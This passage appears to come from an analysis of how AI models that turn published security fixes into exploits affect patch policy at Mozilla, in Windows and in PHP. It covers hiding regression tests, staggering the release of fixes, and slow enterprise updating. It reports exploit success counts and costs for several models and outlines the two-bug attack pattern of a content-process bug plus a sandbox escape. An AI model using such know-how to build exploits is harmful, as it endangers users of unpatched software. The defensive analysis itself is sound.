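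Mozilla has also gone back to hiding its regression tests until the fix is released. A regression test checks that an old bug has not returned, often by trying to trigger it, so it can show an attacker exactly how the bug works. Mozilla had relaxed this rule by January 2026, reasoning that AI tools often made the precaution not worth a developer's time. Developers were to hold back a test only if the flaw was unusually hard to understand or trigger, and then to add it at least four weeks after the release.

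Anthropic's experiment gives some support to both policies. Mythos Preview could still trigger 14 of the 18 flaws after the researchers removed the tests from the fixes, so hiding tests will not do much against the strongest models. It helps more against weaker ones. Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, triggered only two of the flaws, and published tests would have given a model like that the part it could not do itself. But open models will soon catch up, and in the meantime outside developers who work on the repaired code have no public test for checking whether they have brought the bug back.

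Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until release, which would close the first part of the gap. But Mozilla develops Firefox in public and relies on volunteers to test new versions. Secrecy would also stop working on the day of the release, because attackers could then work from the released fixes. Mythos Preview produced working attacks from eight of 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, at an average cost of about $2,000, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows.

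### Staggering the fixes

An attacker normally needs at least two bugs, one to take over a content process and another to escape the sandbox. If fixes for both kinds become public at the same time, an attacker may be able to work out the whole attack from Mozilla's code. Mozilla plans to follow Holley's newest idea and publish the fixes at different times, so that the risky periods for different layers of defence do not overlap.

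Suppose, for example, that an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw a published fix reveals, Mozilla ships each fix seven days after publishing it, and most users have installed it three days after that.

| Day | Both fixes published together | Fixes staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both fixes become public | The content-process fix becomes public; the sandbox fix stays private |
| 2 | The attacker can use both bugs | The attacker can use the content-process bug but cannot leave the sandbox |
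| 7 | Mozilla ships both fixes | Mozilla ships the content-process fix |
| 10 | Most users have both fixes | Most users have the content-process fix; the sandbox fix becomes public |
| 12 | Most users are safe from both bugs | The attacker can use the sandbox bug, but most users no longer have the other one |
| 17 | | Mozilla ships the sandbox fix |
| 20 | | Most users have both fixes |

If Mozilla publishes the fixes together, most users are vulnerable to the complete attack from day 2 until they update, which for some is day 10. If it staggers them, an attacker who relies only on published fixes can never use both bugs at once against someone who updates promptly.

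The drawback is that the sandbox bug stays in Firefox until day 20 instead of day 10, so anyone who finds it independently has ten more days to use it. The models that make it easier to work out an exploit from a fix also make independent discovery more likely.

Staggering fixes could lengthen delays when there are many bugs. Mozilla would publish content-process fixes on days 0, 20 and 40, and sandbox fixes on days 10, 30 and 50. A content-process fix finished on day 1 would wait until day 20 and not reach most users until day 30. Without staggering, it would reach them by about day 11 at the latest. If Mozilla could shorten each period from ten days to five, the longest wait would fall by half, so staggering works best with faster releases.

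Staggering doesn't protect people who skip updates. On day 12, someone still using the version from day 0 has both bugs, and both fixes are public. Engineers also have to put each bug in the right group, because the periods could overlap if a flaw in code that both processes share ends up in the wrong one.

An attacker who has one private bug needs only one more from Mozilla. GLM 5.3's attacks on the latest versions worked this way, so staggering would probably not have stopped them. Mozilla is counting on its own searches to make that private bug hard to find. Its plan therefore depends on how many bugs remain in Firefox. Epoch AI's result suggests that enough remained in October for a cheap model to find one.

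Mozilla has not said when it will start. According to Holley, it would have to coordinate several development processes, and it does not want the plan to slow down its fixes. A strict schedule like the one in the example would slow them, so Mozilla may separate the periods only partly. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting answer is to have fewer bugs to fix, by moving important code to languages like Rust or adding defences that block whole kinds of attack.

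### Slow updates and the PHP flaws

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, as Xiao and colleagues point out. It downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Some users still update late, and Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Mozilla keeps bug reports private until most users have the update.

Companies usually install updates more slowly. Under the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, an update typically takes seven days to be offered to 90% of a company's devices, and Windows forces a restart only on day 11. Many companies also delay fixes for flaws that the software's maker thinks are unlikely to be attacked. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete attack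 from one. Medical devices and factory equipment can take even longer to update because their owners often have to wait for a fixed maintenance period.

In late October 2026, companies faced a widely publicised flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Unlike Firefox, PHP runs on servers, where an administrator or hosting company usually has to install the fix. More flaws followed in November, in the web server Nginx, in the programming languages Ruby and Java, and again in PHP. In *Why Johnny Can't Patch*, Farquhar (2026), who has worked on corporate vulnerabilities for almost 25 years, wrote that so many flaws in quick succession had strained the industry. Large companies already struggled to install updates on time. If AI doubles the number of urgent fixes, a company whose staff could barely keep up before will fall behind, even if every fix is ready on the day the flaw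 becomes public.

### The share of flaws that attackers use

Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker with an exploit still has to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection, and that AI may not have sped up all of these steps equally. Attackers may therefore leave many flaws unused even as exploits become cheaper.

But if attackers keep using the same small share of the flaws people find, they will use more flaws as the total grows. Suppose people find 50,000 flaws in one year and attackers use 1.4% of them, or 700. If people find 100,000 the next year, the same share would be 1,400. The share would have to fall to 0.7% for the number to stay at 700. The harm might not double, though, because some of the extra flaws might be in little-used software.

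Z.ai released GLM 5.3 only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how attackers will use a model that can turn a fix into an exploit within two days.
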